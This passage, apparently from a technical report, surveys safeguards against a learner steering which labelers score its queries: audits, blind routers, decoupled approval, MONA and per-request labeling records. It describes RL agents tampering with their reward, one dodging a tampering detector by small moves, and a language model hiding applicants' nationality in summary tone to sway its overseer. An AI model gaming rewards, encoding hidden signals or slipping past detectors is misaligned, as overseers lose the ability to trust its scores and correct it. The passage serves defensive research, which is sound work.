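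Contested items have no gold labels, so the auditor has to compare the results with the stated target. If the target is the full distribution of answers in the pool, 96% is far off, regardless of why the router chose the labelers it did. If the target is the majority answer, the audit is inconclusive, because at 51% with a 7-point margin of error, the majority could be on either side.

The 7-point margin also applies only to this pool of labelers. If 20 people with fixed views gave all 200 answers, the margin for the wider population they came from would be about 22 points. Detecting small effects requires a larger audit, with about 2,400 random items for a 2-point margin. The learner also mustn't be able to tell which items are in the audit, or it could treat them differently.

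Such an audit matters most for systems that collect only one label per item, such as OLAS, because their records contain no second label to compare it with.

### A router that can't see the learner's predictions

A separate router can prevent some steering if it receives the items, the prices and the fixed scores, but not the learner's predictions or reward. It then can't base its choice of labeler on who is likely to confirm a prediction or earn the learner a reward.

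A blind router loses useful information. It couldn't apply OLAS's sorting rule, for instance, without another measure of difficulty. In the earlier test on music clips, that rule beat choosing labelers at random by only about 0.02 in F1 score, so a blind router that did no worse than random would have lost little there.

A learner that can't control the router may still be able to influence it. If the router always sends medical questions to a labeler who leans toward yes, a learner that benefits from yes labels can submit more medical questions. It might also reword a question so that the router classifies it as medical. Random assignment makes the first tactic much less useful, and giving the router the original item instead of the learner's summary prevents the second.

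### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier design for agents that learn from a person's scores but can interfere with how those scores reach them. Ordinarily, such an agent takes an action and receives a score for it. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, takes one and asks for a score on the other.

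Suppose doing the job deserves a score of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. An ordinary agent gets 10 for pressing the button and 1 for doing the job, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose a decoupled agent takes each action half the time. The button presses add an average of 5 to the scores for both actions, so the job averages 6, the button averages 5, and the agent learns to do the job.

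The general argument takes one line. Let $a$ be the action the agent takes, $k$ the one it asks about, $\delta(k)$ the honest score and $c(a)$ the distortion. In the policy-gradient version, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c(a))\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ is the direction of change that makes the agent more likely to choose $k$. It averages to zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so the distortion disappears from the average update.

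Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D world where agents collect apples and the distance between two movable blocks encodes the score. An agent could tamper with its score by pushing a block.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
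| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Scores the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval of each action, which gives the agent no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed. These results are averages over only two training runs per agent.

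Independent draws weren't always enough. In a small test of a version based on Q-learning, another standard training method, the agent clearly favored the right action in 98% of runs when it weighted updates by the inverse of the query's probability, but in only 15% when it didn't. As its policy changed, the agent's chances of tampering and of asking about tampering rose together, so those questions tended to coincide with inflated scores. The January and February example fails in the same way.

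Decoupling's main weakness for choosing labelers is its assumption that a distortion affects every question equally. It cancels the effect of choosing a labeler who adds 2 points to every score, but not the effect of choosing one who adds points only to "yes". Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is probably too strong for many real settings.

### What followed decoupled approval

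In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a related method for language models that work in several steps. It rewards each step for what an overseer expects that step to achieve, rather than for its later results. In one test, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly.

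With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it didn't. The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgment with the decision of a separate, frozen model, an approach they relate to decoupled approval. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. A separate router with fixed rules could have the same weakness if the learner controls the router's input.

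MONA removes the incentive to prepare a labeler now for a favorable answer later, for instance by helping a lenient labeler pass the accuracy test. It doesn't remove the incentive to pick a lenient labeler for the current question, because that takes only one step. It may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. Neither their experiments nor those of Uesato and colleagues let an agent choose among labelers, so both methods are untested against this kind of steering.

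### Recording who labeled what

Weighting and audits depend on records that published work often lacks. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 labeling tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers often reported how labelers were recruited, their expertise and how much they labeled. They often left out training, language proficiency, pay, demographic details, agreement between labelers and how disagreements were resolved. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven.

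A language model extracted these details. It agreed with a human-checked sample about as well as people agreed with each other (0.606 against 0.585, where 1 is perfect), so some entries contain errors. The study also recommends minimum reporting standards. Its scheme has seven headings, including recruitment, workload and quality control, but none specifically for how a project assigned items to labelers.

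*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) offers a machine-readable format that records whether a dataset's labels came from one or several experts, one or several non-experts, an AI model or an automatic process. Its definition of an expert includes members of the task's target demographic, which is useful for subjective tasks. But the format describes the dataset as a whole, so an auditor would still need a record of who labeled each item.

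For every request, a record that supports weighting and audits would include:

- the item, the time and the exact question;
- a code for the labeler, or the version of the model;
- all the labelers who were eligible, with each one's score, price and chance of selection;
- the learner's prediction before the request;
- the answer or refusal.

Before the answer arrives, the system should save everything except the last entry, so that nobody can adjust the probabilities afterwards. Storage is cheap, but the records create a privacy risk because, as Mehrotra and colleagues warn, demographic details can identify people. The records would also show a learner which labelers tend to say yes, so the learner shouldn't have access to the records.

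### Matching safeguards to causes

| Safeguard | Cause of steering it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated target population | Picking a target to fit the labels | The pool doesn't match the target |
| Gold items chosen by someone else | Tests that favor certain labelers | Contested items have no gold labels |
| Scores fixed in advance | Rating labelers by the learner's own predictions | Scores are outdated or already biased |
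| Full confusion matrices | Different leans behind equal accuracy | Matrices are wrong, or cutoffs restore the gap |
| Random choice among equals | Tie-breaking by price or agreement | The pool itself leans one way |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Uneven use of labelers | Some labelers have no chance of selection |
| Random audit with gold items | Any routing effect, which it detects but doesn't prevent | The audit is too small or the learner recognises it |
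| Router blind to predictions and reward | Choosing labelers for their likely answers | The learner controls the items or their wording |
| Decoupled approval | Actions that inflate their own scores | A labeler favors one particular answer |
| Record of every request | Routing that nobody can check | The learner gains access to the record |
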